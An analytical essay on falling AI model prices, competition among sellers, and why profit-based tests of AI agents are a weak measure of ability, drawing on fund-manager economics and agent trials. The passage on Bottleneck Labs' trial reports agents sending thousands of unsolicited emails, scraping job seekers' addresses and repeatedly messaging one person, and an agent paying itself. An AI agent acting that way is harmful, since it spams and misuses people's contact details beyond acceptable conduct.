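Epoch AI, a research institute, tracked the cheapest model that could reach a given score on a standard test. In March 2023 OpenAI's GPT-4 scored 33% on GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level science questions, and cost $37.50 per million tokens. By December 2024 a small model called Phi 4 scored 53% and cost 12 cents per million. The price of matching GPT-4's score on this test fell about 40-fold a year, and prices for other scores and tests fell between 9-fold and 900-fold a year. The fastest falls were the most recent, and Epoch AI was unsure whether they would last.

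Newer models often write out a long chain of reasoning before answering, so an answer can cost more even when each token costs less. Gundlach and colleagues therefore multiplied each model's token price by the number of tokens it used on a test. By this measure, the cost of achieving a given score fell by a factor of 5 to 10 per year between April 2024 and November 2025.

A newer Epoch AI report by Luke Emberson and David Roodman, *The Plunging Price of Thought* (September 2026), also counts the tokens used and covers five tests of mathematics, science and games. According to Hindustan Times' *AI gets cheaper, but human thought remains priceless*, the report estimates that prices fell about 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year. In one example from the report, which Tom's Hardware's *The price of AI is crashing* repeats, OpenAI's o3 cost 30 cents a question on GPQA Diamond, and the company's GPT-5.6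 Luna reached the same score about a year and a half later for 0.04 cents a question.

Other researchers find that prices are falling much more slowly. Du (2026), in *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, estimates that prices halve every 1.1 years among the cheapest models and every 1.55 years among mid-range ones. Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, used 21,024 posted prices and a capability scale based on 4,605 test scores to compare prices in different months at the same level of capability. Zhu's main estimate is that the price per token falls by about 40% a year.

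The differences are easier to see in dollars. Suppose a job needs $5 of AI today. If each trend continued, the same job a year later would cost:

| Estimate | What stays fixed | Period | Cost after a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, token prices | test score | April 2023 – March 2025 | 0.6 to 56 cents |
| Emberson and Roodman | test score, with tokens counted | 2023 – 2026 | 38 cents |
| Gundlach and colleagues | test score, with tokens counted | April 2024 – November 2025 | 50 cents to $1 |
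| Du | price tier of the model | 2020 – 2026 | $2.66 to $3.20 |
| Zhu, main estimate | measured capability, per token | January 2025 – July 2026 | $3.00 |
| Zhu, same model | the model itself | January 2025 – July 2026 | $4.66 |

Zhu's main estimate is itself uncertain, with a 95% range from $2.05 to $4.48.

### Why the estimates disagree

Some of the gap arises because the researchers measure different users' costs. Emberson and Roodman track the cheapest way to reach a given score, so their trend applies to a user who always switches to the cheapest suitable model. Pplware's *Nem a eletricidade, nem as baterias*, which summarizes their work, points out that real users don't always do this. Zhu's figures cover the whole market, including models that were never the cheapest choice.

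Zhu also shows that users save little unless they switch models. The posted price of any one model fell by only 7% a year. All of the 40% fall came from new models that were more capable than older ones at similar prices, and half of it came in February and September 2025, two months when such models appeared.

This makes switching almost compulsory for a seller of reports. Suppose the seller stays on last year's model, at about $4.66 a report, while a new rival uses the cheapest model that is good enough, at 38 cents. The rival can charge $1 and make 62 cents a report, but the older business would lose about $3.66 on every report it sold at that price.

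Costs also fall faster when a capability is new. Emberson and Roodman found that the cost of a given score fell by an average of 66% a quarter just after a model first reached it, and by 32% a quarter two years later. Over a full year, those rates would reduce the cost about 75-fold and 5-fold. One possible reason, which they did not test, is that the first company to reach a new level can charge extra until its rivals catch up. The restaurant report's price fell for the same reason.

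Gundlach and colleagues found that prices of closed models fell slightly faster than those of open-weight models. They attribute the difference partly to competition, since open-weight models had little extra margin to lose. Among models that scored between 40% and 60% on GPQA Diamond, closed models had a sudden price drop that open ones did not. But they think most of the fall in prices came from better algorithms, whose contribution they estimate at about 3-fold a year.

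If developers train models to do well on popular tests, a cheap model can match an expensive model's score without being as useful, and prices will seem to fall faster than they do. Zhu found signs of this in six of the ten tests that linked older models to newer ones. Without those six, the main estimate drops from 40% a year to about 29% and is no longer statistically distinguishable from zero.

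### What sellers paid in 2026

Suppose an agent reads 500,000 tokens and writes 50,000 to produce one report. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests models, lists the July 2026 launch prices of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 family. The largest model, Sol, cost $5 per million tokens read and $30 per million written, so the report would cost $4. The smallest, Luna, cost $1 and $6, so the report would cost 80 cents.

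By early September OpenAI had cut Luna's price by 80%, which brings the cost of the report down to 16 cents. If Luna was good enough to replace Sol, a seller who switched would have seen costs fall by 96% in about two months. Small models have been catching up quickly with larger ones. Luna at its highest setting scores 51 on a general index, the same as the full-size GPT-5.4, according to the newsletter Latent Space.

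PYMNTS's *AI Labs Stop Competing on Smarts and Start Competing on Price* reported that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had all lowered their prices or held them steady within six weeks that summer. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 in September at $4 and $20, less than its predecessor Opus 5, according to Xataka's *La Ley de Moore se queda corta*. The report would cost $3 with that model.

The Ramp figures show what businesses paid after choosing among these models. The average price fell 41% between March and early September 2026, from $1.15 to 68 cents per million tokens. Zhu found no fall in quality-adjusted list prices from January to July, but the two findings don't necessarily conflict. Ramp's average includes businesses that moved to cheaper, simpler models. The share of tokens going to the most advanced models fell from 53% in early August to 45% by September. Ramp's data also include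 the August price cuts, which Zhu's main period leaves out.

Costs have risen for a business that always wants the best model. Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running the leading models on their tests rose 3-fold to 18-fold a year, because those models were bigger and did more reasoning.

It is also unclear whether completing a whole task has become cheaper. An early version of Zhu's paper reported a result on the price per completed task, but Zhu withdrew it in the November 2026 version, and the new estimates are consistent with either a rise or a fall. Zhu had only one measurement of each model's token use per task, from summer 2026, and had to apply it to earlier months. Zhu's data also covered only 14 of the 87 models that set the lowest costs in Emberson and Roodman's study, so the data can't confirm or contradict that study's 13-fold figure.

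Agents can use up the savings by making more requests to a model. One job may involve dozens, where a chatbot would need one. Clubic's *L’IA coûte 725 fois moins cher* cites a forecast by the research firm Gartner that the AI cost of a process run by agents could grow more than fivefold by 2028, even though models are becoming more efficient. Sellers might choose to spend more on requests to produce a better report than their rivals, and this competition over quality would keep *C* high.

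### Freelancers and their cover letters

Online freelance markets offer evidence of how the sudden arrival of a cheap substitute affects human sellers. In *The Short-Term Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Employment* (2023), Hui, Reshef and Zhou compared Upwork freelancers in occupations exposed to ChatGPT, such as copy-editing, with those in less exposed occupations. After ChatGPT came out, the exposed group got about 2% fewer contracts a month and earned about 5% less.

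Earnings fell by more than the number of contracts, so the average contract must have paid about 3% less. Either lower rates or smaller jobs could explain this. The effect was modest, but the study covers only the first months and a much weaker model than those of 2026.

The Huxiu essay summarises a study of what happens when all sellers gain the same skill. Freelancer.com, a similar platform, introduced a tool that wrote cover letters for applicants. The letters matched the job descriptions better, and weak writers improved the most. But the correlation between a well-matched letter and a reply from the employer fell by about 51%, and that with getting hired fell by about 79%. Employers instead paid more attention to applicants' past reviews, which are harder to fake. The overall rate of hiring did not visibly change.

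In a made-up example, ten people apply for each job. Two write excellent letters and each have a 30% chance of getting it, while the other eight have a 5% chance each. Once the tool makes all ten letters equally good, everyone has a 10% chance. The two good writers' chances have fallen by two thirds, even though their writing is no worse. The average chance is 10% both before and after, because there is one job for every ten applicants. In the profit formula, writing skill had raised *p* for those two only because the others lacked it.

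The essay also describes a randomised experiment in which an online labour platform gave some employers AI drafts of their job descriptions. These employers were 19% more likely to post a job and spent 44% less time writing the description. The researchers found no increase in hiring, but freelancers spent extra time applying for the additional jobs, about six times what the employers had saved. An agent that bids on such jobs would have more apparent opportunities *n* but a lower chance of winning each one, and every bid would still use some of its resources.

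### The cost of a fixed bundle of projects

Test questions are a poor stand-in for services that people buy. The Remote Labor Index (Mazeika and colleagues, 2025) gives AI agents real freelance projects and has people judge whether a client would accept the results. It also measures how much less all the projects would cost if each went to the cheapest supplier, human or AI, that could do it acceptably. Zhu describes the index as built to measure economically valued work, but could find results for only 12 models.

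Suppose a bundle contains 100 projects that freelancers would do for $200 each, or $20,000 in all. If an AI agent can do five of them acceptably for $2 each, the bundle costs $19,010, or about 5% less. If AI then becomes ten times cheaper, the bundle costs $19,001, only $9 less. But if the agent instead learns to do 20 of the projects at $2 each, the bundle costs $16,040, about 20% below the original $20,000. While agents still fail at most projects, making them more capable lowers the bundle's cost far more than making them cheaper.

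The example also shows why earnings may not reflect an improvement that benefits buyers. If many sellers use the same agent, the cost-gap rule lowers the price of each of the first five projects from $200 to about $2. Buyers save about $990 in total, while the sellers together take in about $10 and make no profit. Progress that shows up in the bundle's cost would barely register in a money-earning test.

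### Seven agents with hardly any visitors

Bottleneck Labs' 72-hour trial, in which seven agents used about $2,800 worth of AI and took in no money from customers, seems to fit this account. The agents also offered the kind of services that buyers could get directly from a chatbot. Grok 4.5 offered to rewrite job seekers' résumés, GPT-5.6 Sol offered to fix a web page in 48 hours, and Qwen 3.8 offered to check public software code for problems.

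But the agents reached almost no one who could buy, so the trial does not show that competition removed their profits. Bottleneck Labs counted 76 paid ad impressions and 11 genuine visitors across all seven agents, and none became a user. Even if each visitor to an online shop has a 2% chance of buying, 11 visitors produce no sale 80% of the time, so an agent with no rivals would probably have sold nothing either.

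The agents sent 2,797 emails, a larger sample. If one in a thousand had led to a sale, they could have expected about three sales. But the emails were unsolicited messages from unknown senders, and some people got several. Grok took 373 addresses from an online thread where people were looking for work, and one recipient complained publicly of hearing from it about three times a day. Recipients may have deleted the emails because they were spam, rather than because they had found a cheaper supplier.

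The agents also had little time to earn money. Bottleneck Labs stopped the Qwen and Grok runs early because of the spam, and another agent, Muse, put itself to sleep for more than 40 hours straight. The only money that came in was $5 that Grok paid itself.

At least one piece of work had some value to its recipient. Qwen persuaded a software developer to recommend its code-checking service online in exchange for a free check, and he wrote that he found the check useful. His comment doesn't show what he would have paid for it, or whether he could have got the same check elsewhere for less.

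Competition may still have affected the agents at an earlier step. Other advertisers bid up the price of ads, and email services limit how much a new account can send because of years of spam. The trial can't separate the effects of these obstacles from those of the agents' own poor choices. A better experiment would send every agent the same number of interested visitors and vary how many rivals offered the same service.

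The seven agents earned no revenue, so cheaper AI would not have made their businesses profitable. If the models had cost a tenth as much, the agents' combined loss would have been about $640 instead of $3,160.

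## Where profits survive and what they say about ability

Some sellers stay profitable for years in markets full of rivals. A defender of money-earning tests can argue from such cases that competition makes the score more informative. Any real business has rivals, so a test without them leaves out part of the job. An agent that makes money despite competition has found something its rivals missed, such as a product nobody else sells or a supplier nobody else has called. An exam can hardly test for that, because whoever writes the answer key must already know the answer.

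Berk and van Binsbergen (2014), in *Measuring Skill in the Mutual Fund Industry*, discuss fund managers who favoured small companies or cheap shares before these strategies were widely known. In the 1990s the investment company Vanguard began to sell index funds that followed the same strategies. An index fund buys every share on a list, so the strategies no longer took skill to follow. A researcher who compares a manager from 1980 with those later funds gives the manager no credit for finding the strategy first, although the money the manager earned at the time does reflect that skill.

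A score that depends on opponents can still be useful. Chess ratings depend on opponents, and few people doubt that a high rating shows ability.

### Improving while earning less

But a score of this kind measures an agent's lead over its rivals, and that lead can shrink while the agent improves. The agent that repairs websites at a cost of $5 each can charge just under $10, because its rival's cost is $10. It keeps almost $5 per repair. If a year later its cost has fallen to $2 and its rival's to $3, it keeps less than $1. Its profit per repair has fallen by about 80%, even though it is two and a half times as efficient.

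Something similar seems to have happened to fund managers. Taylor, Pastor and Stambaugh (2015), in *Scale and Skill in Active Management*, found that managers became more skilled over time but that their funds did not perform better, because the industry also grew and more money competed for the same opportunities. *Alpha and the Paradox of Skill*, an article on an investment site, quotes figures from a 2013 draft of the study, which covered more than 3,000 funds. The average fund's skill rose from −0.05% a month in 1979 to 0.13% a month in 2011, an increase of about 2.2 percentage points when annualized. Separating skill from performance requires estimating how much the industry's growth reduced each fund's returns, so these figures are less certain than recorded returns.

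The same article also estimates that the proportion of skilled managers fell from about 10% to 1.6% over the period. Both findings can be true if this estimate counts managers as skilled only when their returns beat the market. Someone who saw only the returns would have concluded that skill was disappearing.

A relative score may still suit Suleyman's interest in a system's impact on the world, because how much wealth an agent can gain depends on its current rivals.

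But even within a single year, a profit may be weak evidence of the agent's ability. One way to check is to imagine the same agent working for a different owner, with the same instructions and the same $100,000. Any profit that would disappear with the change of owner came from the first owner.

### What the better bargainer gains

The most direct way to profit is to have a better model than rivals do. *Project Deal* (2026) is Anthropic's own account of the experiment in which Claude agents traded employees' possessions. It compares Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's leading model, with Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest. Claude first interviewed each employee for less than ten minutes about what to buy and sell. The agents then posted listings, made offers and agreed prices with no further human involvement.

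Anthropic ran the market four times but carried out the trades from only one run, in which every agent used Opus. Those agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total. Two of the other runs mixed Opus and Haiku.

Anthropic compared sales of the same item across all four runs and estimates that an Opus agent got $2.68 more than a Haiku agent when selling and paid $2.45 less when buying. These differences are about 13% and 12% of the average price of $20.05. Both are statistically significant, though Anthropic notes that the estimates may be too high if Opus agents picked better deals to pursue.

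The advantage of a stronger model depends on what the other side uses. In a market where everyone has Haiku, a person who sells one item and buys another of similar value gains $5.13 by being the only one to switch to Opus, receiving $2.68 more for the first item and paying $2.45 less for the second. If everyone switches, both effects apply to every deal, and prices rise by 23 cents. The person then receives 23 cents more for one item and pays 23 cents more for the other, so the gain is zero even though everyone's agent bargains better than before.

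The benefit from the extra deals that Opus users made might not cancel out if everyone upgraded, since a deal between willing traders usually leaves both better off. Everyone could gain if stronger models find matches that weaker ones would miss. However, Opus users may have taken some of those deals from Haiku users who would otherwise have made them.

Another price gap in the account is larger but less reliable. Opus agents sold to Haiku agents at an average price of $24.18, compared with $18.63 when both agents used Opus. This $5.55 gap is more than twice the buyer's advantage that Anthropic found for the same item, but the averages cover different goods, so the Haiku buyers may have bought more expensive things.

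The bargaining advantage belongs to the agent, since the agent would keep it under a new owner. Owners' instructions made little difference. People who told their agents to negotiate aggressively sold items for about $6 more, but they had also set asking prices about $26 higher, and Anthropic found no reliable effect after accounting for that difference. Exclusive access to a stronger model, however, belongs to the owner or the AI company. An owner who rents the best model on the market has no advantage over anyone else who rents it.

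### The value of a four-month lead

Suppose an AI company keeps its best model to itself and uses it to run a business. The lead is worth whatever the business earns before rivals catch up. If its extra profit is *π* a month and the lead lasts *T* months, then

value of the lead = *π* × *T*

How far open-weight models lag behind closed ones gives a rough idea of *T*. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, Epoch AI took the best open-weight model available and found the latest date when the best closed model was not significantly better. That date was four months earlier on average. Gaining $900,000 in four months requires making $225,000 a month.

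The answer changes a lot with the length of the lead:

| Rivals catch up after | Profit needed each month | Monthly sales at a $5 margin | Monthly growth from $100,000 to $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | $300,000 | 60,000 | 115% |
| 4 months | $225,000 | 45,000 | 78% |
| 6 months | $150,000 | 30,000 | 47% |
| 8 months | $112,500 | 22,500 | 33% |

The last column applies to an agent that reinvests all its profit, so that it earns less at first and more later.

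Each row has some support. Epoch AI's earlier estimate, for January 2023 to October 2025, was three months. Its main 2026 estimate counts an open model as matching a closed one if the difference in their scores is small enough to be chance. If the open model has to score higher, the estimate rises to six months. The true lag could be longer still, because open models tend to do worse on tests whose questions are private and because AI companies don't always release their best models. *How far behind are open models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, concludes that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two, which would turn a four-month lag into nearly eight months. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports a lag of about seven months on one of the organization's own tests, which uses photos of furniture assembly.

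A lead usually shrinks gradually. If monthly profit falls steadily to zero over four months as rivals improve, it has to start at $450,000 to total $900,000.

The lag between models is also only a rough guide to how long it takes to copy a business. Copying can be faster, since a rival who sees a product selling well may be able to use an ordinary model to order the same product from the same factory within days. The rival's model only has to be good enough for the job. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, judged that the recent open models GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 could do many of the coding and agent tasks that had brought Anthropic its revenue, even though closed models still led. Copying can also take years if customers trust the first seller or if that seller holds a patent.

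### New products and the innovator's share

A new product has no direct rivals at first, so its seller can charge close to what buyers think it is worth. The profit lasts until others copy the product or make something better. The economist William Nordhaus estimated in *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy* (2004) that innovators captured about 2.2% of the total value that innovation created in the United States between 1948 and 2001. Buyers got most of the rest, largely through lower prices.

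If that average applied to an agent, it would have to create about $41 million of value to gain $900,000. An agent that invented something worth $4 million to its buyers would gain about $88,000, far short of Suleyman's target. A money-earning test therefore measures only a small part of the value a good invention creates.

Nordhaus's figure is an average over a whole economy, and a single innovator can keep much more or nothing at all. It combines his estimates that innovators kept about 7% of the value at first and that their profits then eroded by about 20% a year. At that rate a profit loses only about 7% in four months, so competition has historically taken far longer than four months to remove most of an innovator's gains. Agents could probably copy many products, especially software, faster than the companies in his data did, but building a factory or getting a drug approved would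 still take time.

Credit for the profit from a new product belongs to the agent if the agent thought of the product and worked out how to make it, and to the owner if the owner supplied the idea or already held the patent. Many cases will be mixed, because an agent that improves an existing product is building on work done before the test began.

### Assets, reputation and customers

Other profits last because the earner has something rivals can't get. Suppose the umbrella seller has a long lease on the best spot outside the station at $20 an afternoon, and other sellers would pay $100 for it. She earns $80 more than she would at the going rate, and so would anyone else who took over the lease. A fast connection to an exchange or a discount on fees works the same way for a trading agent.

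The definition of economic profit already accounts for this. The cost of using an asset includes what someone else would pay to rent it, so a careful scorer would subtract the $80 even though no money changes hands. But a scorer may not know what the lease is worth, and will then credit the agent with income that comes from the owner's property.

Profits that come from reputation are harder to credit to the agent. On Freelancer.com, employers relied more on past reviews once a tool had made everyone's cover letters good. An agent that starts with an account full of five-star reviews has an advantage it didn't earn. If it starts with a new account and collects the reviews during the test, they are partly its own achievement. But reviews stay with the account even if the owner replaces the model behind it, so a later agent may profit from reviews that an earlier one earned.

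Reputation also rewards a better agent only if customers notice its better prices and review it more favorably. In Anthropic's experiment, they mostly did not notice. Participants rated deals on a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 meant fair to both sides. Ratings averaged 4.05 for deals made by Opus agents and 4.06 for those made by Haiku agents. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed run and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their results with Opus and 11 with Haiku, a split that could easily be chance.

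Access to customers is often worth more than either. Bottleneck Labs' seven agents had only 11 genuine visitors between them. An agent with the same skill and a company's list of 100,000 customers would probably have sold something. But the list would stay with the company if the agent changed owners, so most of those sales would be better evidence of the company's reach than of the agent's ability. An agent that builds its own audience during the test deserves credit for it, though 90 days is a short time to do so.

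Sellers can also protect their profits by colluding, and some return has to remain in financial markets to pay for costly information.

### Opportunities that absorb little money

Some opportunities survive because they are too small to attract anyone with high costs. The 290 price gaps between related questions in Polymarket's basketball markets would have yielded about $44 in a month. No trading firm would pay an engineer to collect that, but an agent that costs a few dollars to run might still profit, at least until other cheap agents compete for the same gaps.

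Finding the opportunity takes ability, but its size limits the profit, however able the agent is and however much money the owner has. An owner with $1,000 may be able to invest all of it, while one with $10 million will leave most of it idle and earn a tiny percentage. An agent would need more than 20,000 opportunities of that size to gain $900,000.

The effect is gradual for larger opportunities. A fund manager who finds an undervalued share pushes its price up by buying it, so each extra dollar earns less than the one before. The economists who study mutual funds have worked out what this does to returns as a measure of skill. (A mutual fund pools money from many investors and pays a manager a percentage fee to invest it.)

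### Why skilled managers seem to earn nothing extra

Few mutual funds beat the market consistently, and most that do well one year don't repeat it the next. Berk and Green (2004), in *Mutual Fund Flows and Performance in Rational Markets*, showed that this pattern would appear if managers were skilled and investors behaved sensibly, although many researchers had concluded from it that good results were luck.

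In their model, everyone starts out not knowing how skilled a manager is and learns about it from the fund's results. After a good year, investors raise their estimate of the manager and put more money in. The extra money makes high returns harder to earn, because larger trades move prices more and the manager's best ideas can absorb only so much. Investors keep adding money until they expect to earn no more than in an index fund of equal risk. From then on, the fund does no better than the market on average, however skilled its manager is.

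The algebra is simple in the version that Berk and van Binsbergen use. Suppose a manager who actively invests *q* dollars earns an excess return of *a* − *bq* on each of them. *a* is the return on the first dollar, and *b* measures how quickly it falls as the fund grows. The total extracted from the market is then

*q* × (*a* − *bq*)

The gain is largest when the amount actively invested, *q*, is *a*/(2*b*), and the maximum gain is *a*²/(4*b*). A sensible manager actively invests that amount and puts any further deposits into the index. The manager's income is the fee multiplied by the size of the fund, and investors keep depositing money until that income equals the whole gain.

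In a hypothetical example, two managers each charge a 1% fee. One earns 10% on the first dollar invested and the other earns 20%. For both, the return falls by one percentage point with every $10 million they invest.

| | First manager | Second manager |
|---|---|---|
| Excess return on the first dollar | 10% | 20% |
| Amount actively invested | $50 million | $100 million |
| Total extracted from the market each year | $2.5 million | $10 million |
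| Size of the fund | $250 million | $1 billion |
| Excess return of the whole fund before fees | 1% | 1% |
| Excess return to investors after fees | 0% | 0% |

The second manager extracts four times as much money, but both funds have the same percentage return, so a ranking by returns would place the two managers equal. Before fees, that return equals the fee each manager chose, and after fees it is zero.

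Berk and Green's argument depends on a fund's returns falling as the fund itself grows. Taylor and colleagues found that this effect was not statistically significant once they used methods that avoid bias, though they found strong evidence that funds do worse as the whole industry grows. *Mutual Fund Flows and Performance in Rational Markets (Revisited)* (Farnsworth, 2025) argues that Berk and Green's model mishandles changes in a fund's size that come from its own investment returns, and offers an alternative. The general point still holds as long as something makes returns fall when money arrives. Industry growth does this, but it affects good and bad managers alike, so it wouldn't make their returns equal.

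Berk and Green also explain that the manager keeps the profit because skill is scarce and investors' money is plentiful. Berk and Green (2002), in the working paper of the same title, found that the data were consistent with about 80% of managers having enough skill to earn back their fees. An AI agent's skill may not be scarce, because thousands of people can rent copies of the agent. In that case, by the same reasoning, the profit goes to whoever owns what remains scarce. This could be the AI company if its model is better than all others, or a shop's owner if the shop has the customers.

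### Measuring skill by the money extracted

Berk and van Binsbergen therefore measure skill in dollars. A fund's value added is its excess return before fees multiplied by its size, or

value added = fund size × (return before fees − benchmark return)

They illustrate this with Peter Lynch, who ran Fidelity's Magellan fund. In his first five years, the fund beat its benchmark by 2% a month on about $40 million. In his last five, it beat it by only 0.2% a month, on assets that grew to more than $10 billion. Judged by percentage return, Lynch had become a tenth as good, but the value he added had risen from less than $1 million a month to more than $20 million.

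Their main benchmark is the closest mix of Vanguard index funds that investors could have bought at the time. Against it, the average fund added about $270,000 a month in 2000 dollars between 1977 and 2011, or $3.2 million a year. About half of that came from spreading investors' money over many shares, which Vanguard's own funds also do.

The gains were very uneven. The median fund lost $20,000 a month, and only 43% of funds added any value, while those in the top 1% added at least $7.82 million a month. Differences between funds lasted up to ten years, which would be hard to explain by luck. Investors also seemed to recognise good managers, since the fees a fund collected predicted its later value added better than its past value added did.

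Even so, value added does not separate the manager's contribution from the company's. Fidelity's marketing may have helped Lynch by bringing in money for him to invest. Berk and van Binsbergen note that marketing alone can't extract money from the market, but that it may have made Lynch's skill more valuable. They measure the fund's value added and give no direct evidence that all of it came from people's skill.

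A money-earning test should account for how much capital an agent could use. Suppose one agent earns 50% on $100,000 but can't invest more, and another earns 10% on up to $10 million. In a test that gives each agent $100,000, the first makes $50,000 and the second $10,000. With all the capital it could use, the second would make $1 million while the first would still make $50,000, so the small test ranks them in the wrong order for anyone interested in their economic impact.

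Measuring in dollars doesn't remove the effect of rivals, though. If competition halves *a*, the return on the first dollar, the formula *a*²/(4*b*) gives a quarter of the earlier value, because the manager finds half as much profit in each trade and can invest only half as much before the profit runs out.

### When luck decides the ranking

As agents become more alike, luck accounts for more of the difference in their results. Suppose an agent's return is the sum of its skill and its luck, and the two are unrelated. The spread of each is its standard deviation, a measure of how far agents typically are from the average. Squaring a spread gives its variance, and the variances add up, so

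skill's share = (skill spread)² / ((skill spread)² + (luck spread)²)

With a skill spread of 10 percentage points and a luck spread of 20, skill's share of the variance in results is 100/500, or 20%. If the skill spread falls to 2 points and luck stays the same, skill's share is 4/404, or about 1%. The share falls because the differences in skill between agents have shrunk, and the agents may all have become much better in the meantime.

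In a contest among 20 agents whose results follow the usual bell curve, the winner finishes about 42 points above average with the wider skill spread and about 38 points above with the narrower one. These margins are similar, but the winner's skill is about 8 points above average in the first contest and only 0.4 points above in the second. The second winner's lead comes almost entirely from luck, so winning does not show that it is the best trading agent.

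After a fund's first year, investors in Berk and Green's model adjust their estimate of the manager's skill by the surprise in the fund's return multiplied by skill's share of the variance in returns. If the fund does 10 points better than they expected, they raise the estimate by 2 points when skill's share is 20%, but by only 0.1 points when it is 1%.

Running each agent many times and averaging the results reduces the effect of luck. With the narrower skill spread, it takes 25 independent runs of each agent to bring skill's share back to 20%. Runs in the same market on the same days aren't fully independent, because a crash or a craze affects all of them.

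The luck spread depends on the test, and 20 points is only an illustration. In Wang's trading experiment, two copies of the same agent finished 5.2 points apart on average, which implies a luck spread of about 4.6 points. Skill would then account for 83% of the variance if agents' skill had a spread of 10 points, but 16% if it had a spread of 2. Because both copies traded in the same market, Wang's figure covers only chance in the agent's own choices. It leaves out other kinds of luck, such as a shop happening to stock the right toy before Christmas.

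Skills may not converge everywhere. Epoch AI's estimate of how far open models, which anyone can download, lag behind the best closed ones rose from three months to four. But many agents in the same market run on the same model, like the 3,505 accounts that used Qwen3-235B to trade joke coins. Because their models are equally skilled, these agents' results can differ only because of their owners' instructions, settings and capital, or luck.

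## How to compare earnings from different years

Suppose a company tests a shopkeeping agent in 2024 and it earns $40,000. In 2026 the company tests a new agent with the same capital, instructions and deadline, and it earns $30,000. The company also runs the old agent again in 2026, and it earns only $10,000. The new agent therefore earns three times as much as the old one in the same market. Someone who saw only the first two results might wrongly conclude that agents had become worse.

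### Splitting the change in two

The second run of the old agent lets the company divide the $10,000 fall into two parts:

change in earnings = (new agent in 2026 − old agent in 2026) + (old agent in 2026 − old agent in 2024)

−$10,000 = $20,000 − $30,000

The new agent's improvement over the old one added $20,000, and changes in the market took away $30,000. The $30,000 loss includes the effects of everything that changed outside the agent, such as buyers' tastes and the platform's fees, so competition may explain only some of it.

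This split compares the agents in the 2026 market. It would be just as valid to compare them in the 2024 market, but the answer would probably be different. It depends on what the new agent would have earned in 2024:

| Market used to compare the agents | New agent minus old | Effect of the market | Total change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | +$20,000 | −$30,000 | −$10,000 |
| 2024, if the new agent would have earned $100,000 | +$60,000 | −$70,000 | −$10,000 |
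| 2024, if it would have earned $45,000 | +$5,000 | −$15,000 | −$10,000 |

The last row could describe a market with so few buyers that even an excellent shop could earn little more than the old agent did. Economists have the same difficulty with price indices, which give different results depending on whether they use the first or the last year's purchases as weights. Economists often compromise by averaging the two versions, but doing that here requires a number nobody has.

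No one can measure what the new agent would have earned in 2024, because it did not exist then and that year's buyers and rivals are no longer there to test it against. The figure is also ambiguous, because it depends on how many sellers had the agent. A single copy sent back to 2024 would have been far ahead of every other seller, and much of its $100,000 would have come from being the only copy. If all the sellers had received copies, each might have earned very little.

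### Running the old agent again

A reference agent is an older model that testers run again beside a new one. Both agents face the same market on the same dates, so a recession or a new rival affects both. The GPT-4 trading study instead kept one model fixed while the market changed, so it measured the market's effect on earnings but not the improvement from newer models.

Anthropic changed models in a real shop without keeping a reference agent. In the first phase, a version of Claude Sonnet 3.7 nicknamed Claudius ran the shop and lost money, partly because employees talked it into selling tungsten cubes at a large loss. For the second phase, Anthropic and Andon Labs switched to Claude Sonnet 4.0 and later 4.5, and updated the instructions. Any difference in profit between the phases could therefore come from the models, the instructions or the customers. A second shop with Sonnet 3.7 and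 the new instructions would have helped separate these effects.

The two agents shouldn't share customers, though. If the new agent takes $4,000 of profit from the old one, the old agent's result falls by $4,000 and the new agent's rises by the same amount, which widens the gap by $8,000. The testers could instead choose 20 similar towns and randomly assign ten to each agent.

Comparisons also need enough runs of each agent. Suppose single-run earnings have a standard deviation of $8,000. With one run of each agent, the standard error of the difference is about $11,300, so a $20,000 gap could plausibly be luck. With five runs of each, the standard error is about $5,100, and luck becomes an unlikely explanation.

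Keeping the old agent the same is hard because AI companies retire old models. An open-weight model is a safer choice because testers can keep their own copy, but the result can still depend on who runs it. Aigazine's *Kimi K2 model takes lead on Vending-Bench as top open-source performer* describes how Andon Labs tested the open model Kimi K2 Thinking through another company's service and then through that of its developer, Moonshot, where it finished with a higher net worth.

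An old agent can also fail for reasons that have little to do with its skill. A retail platform may have redesigned its website, leaving the agent unable to click the right buttons, and the suppliers it learned about in training may have closed. Testers can give both agents new tools and a current list of suppliers, but then the old agent is not quite the same one that was tested in 2024.

After a few years the reference agent may earn nothing, which would make "three times as much" meaningless. Testers can avoid this by replacing the reference agent regularly and multiplying the ratios between successive agents. If the 2025 agent earns twice as much as the 2024 agent in 2025, and the 2026 agent earns 1.5 times as much as the 2025 agent in 2026, the linked improvement from the 2024 agent to the 2026 agent is threefold. This assumes that each ratio would be about the same in another year's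 market, which is doubtful if one market rewards bargaining and the next rewards advertising.

### Replaying a past market

In a replay, testers give the agent recorded prices and news from a past period, one day at a time, and calculate what its decisions would have earned. A replay could in principle estimate what the new agent would have earned in 2024, but the historical record is fixed, so the people in it cannot react to the agent.

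Suppose 1,000 shares were for sale at $50.00, another 1,000 at $50.10 and another 1,000 at $50.20. An agent that bought all 3,000 would have paid an average of $50.10. In a simple replay, it could buy them all at $50.00, which adds $300 of imaginary profit. Testers can correct this if they have a record of every offer, but they still don't know how other traders would have responded to such a large purchase.

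Shops are even harder to replay. If every seller charged $12 for an umbrella in 2024, the sales records can't show how many people would have bought one at $9, or how soon other sellers would have matched that price.

A model released in 2026 was probably also trained on news from 2024 about which shares rose and which toys sold out before Christmas. Dehkordi and colleagues found that removing names from the data only partly solves this problem. Testers could restrict the replay to the period after the model's training data ended, but that would rule out 2024. They could instead train a new model only on text written before 2024, but that would be expensive and would produce a different agent.

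Private records may be safer because a model is unlikely to have memorized, for example, a cafe's unpublished emails. In the conference talk *Vending-Bench*, Petersson (2026) described turning the operating histories of real cafes, shops and radio stations into repeatable evaluations. These histories are probably best suited to testing single decisions, such as whether to accept a supplier's offer, because once an agent makes a choice that the real business didn't make, nobody knows what would have happened next.

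### Vending-Bench 2 as a frozen market

A frozen environment can respond to choices that no real shop made, because its designers program how customers react to each price. Every model gets the same rules, prices and customers. Solo runs of Vending-Bench 2 also have no rival sellers, so the scores should measure how well each model does this particular job.

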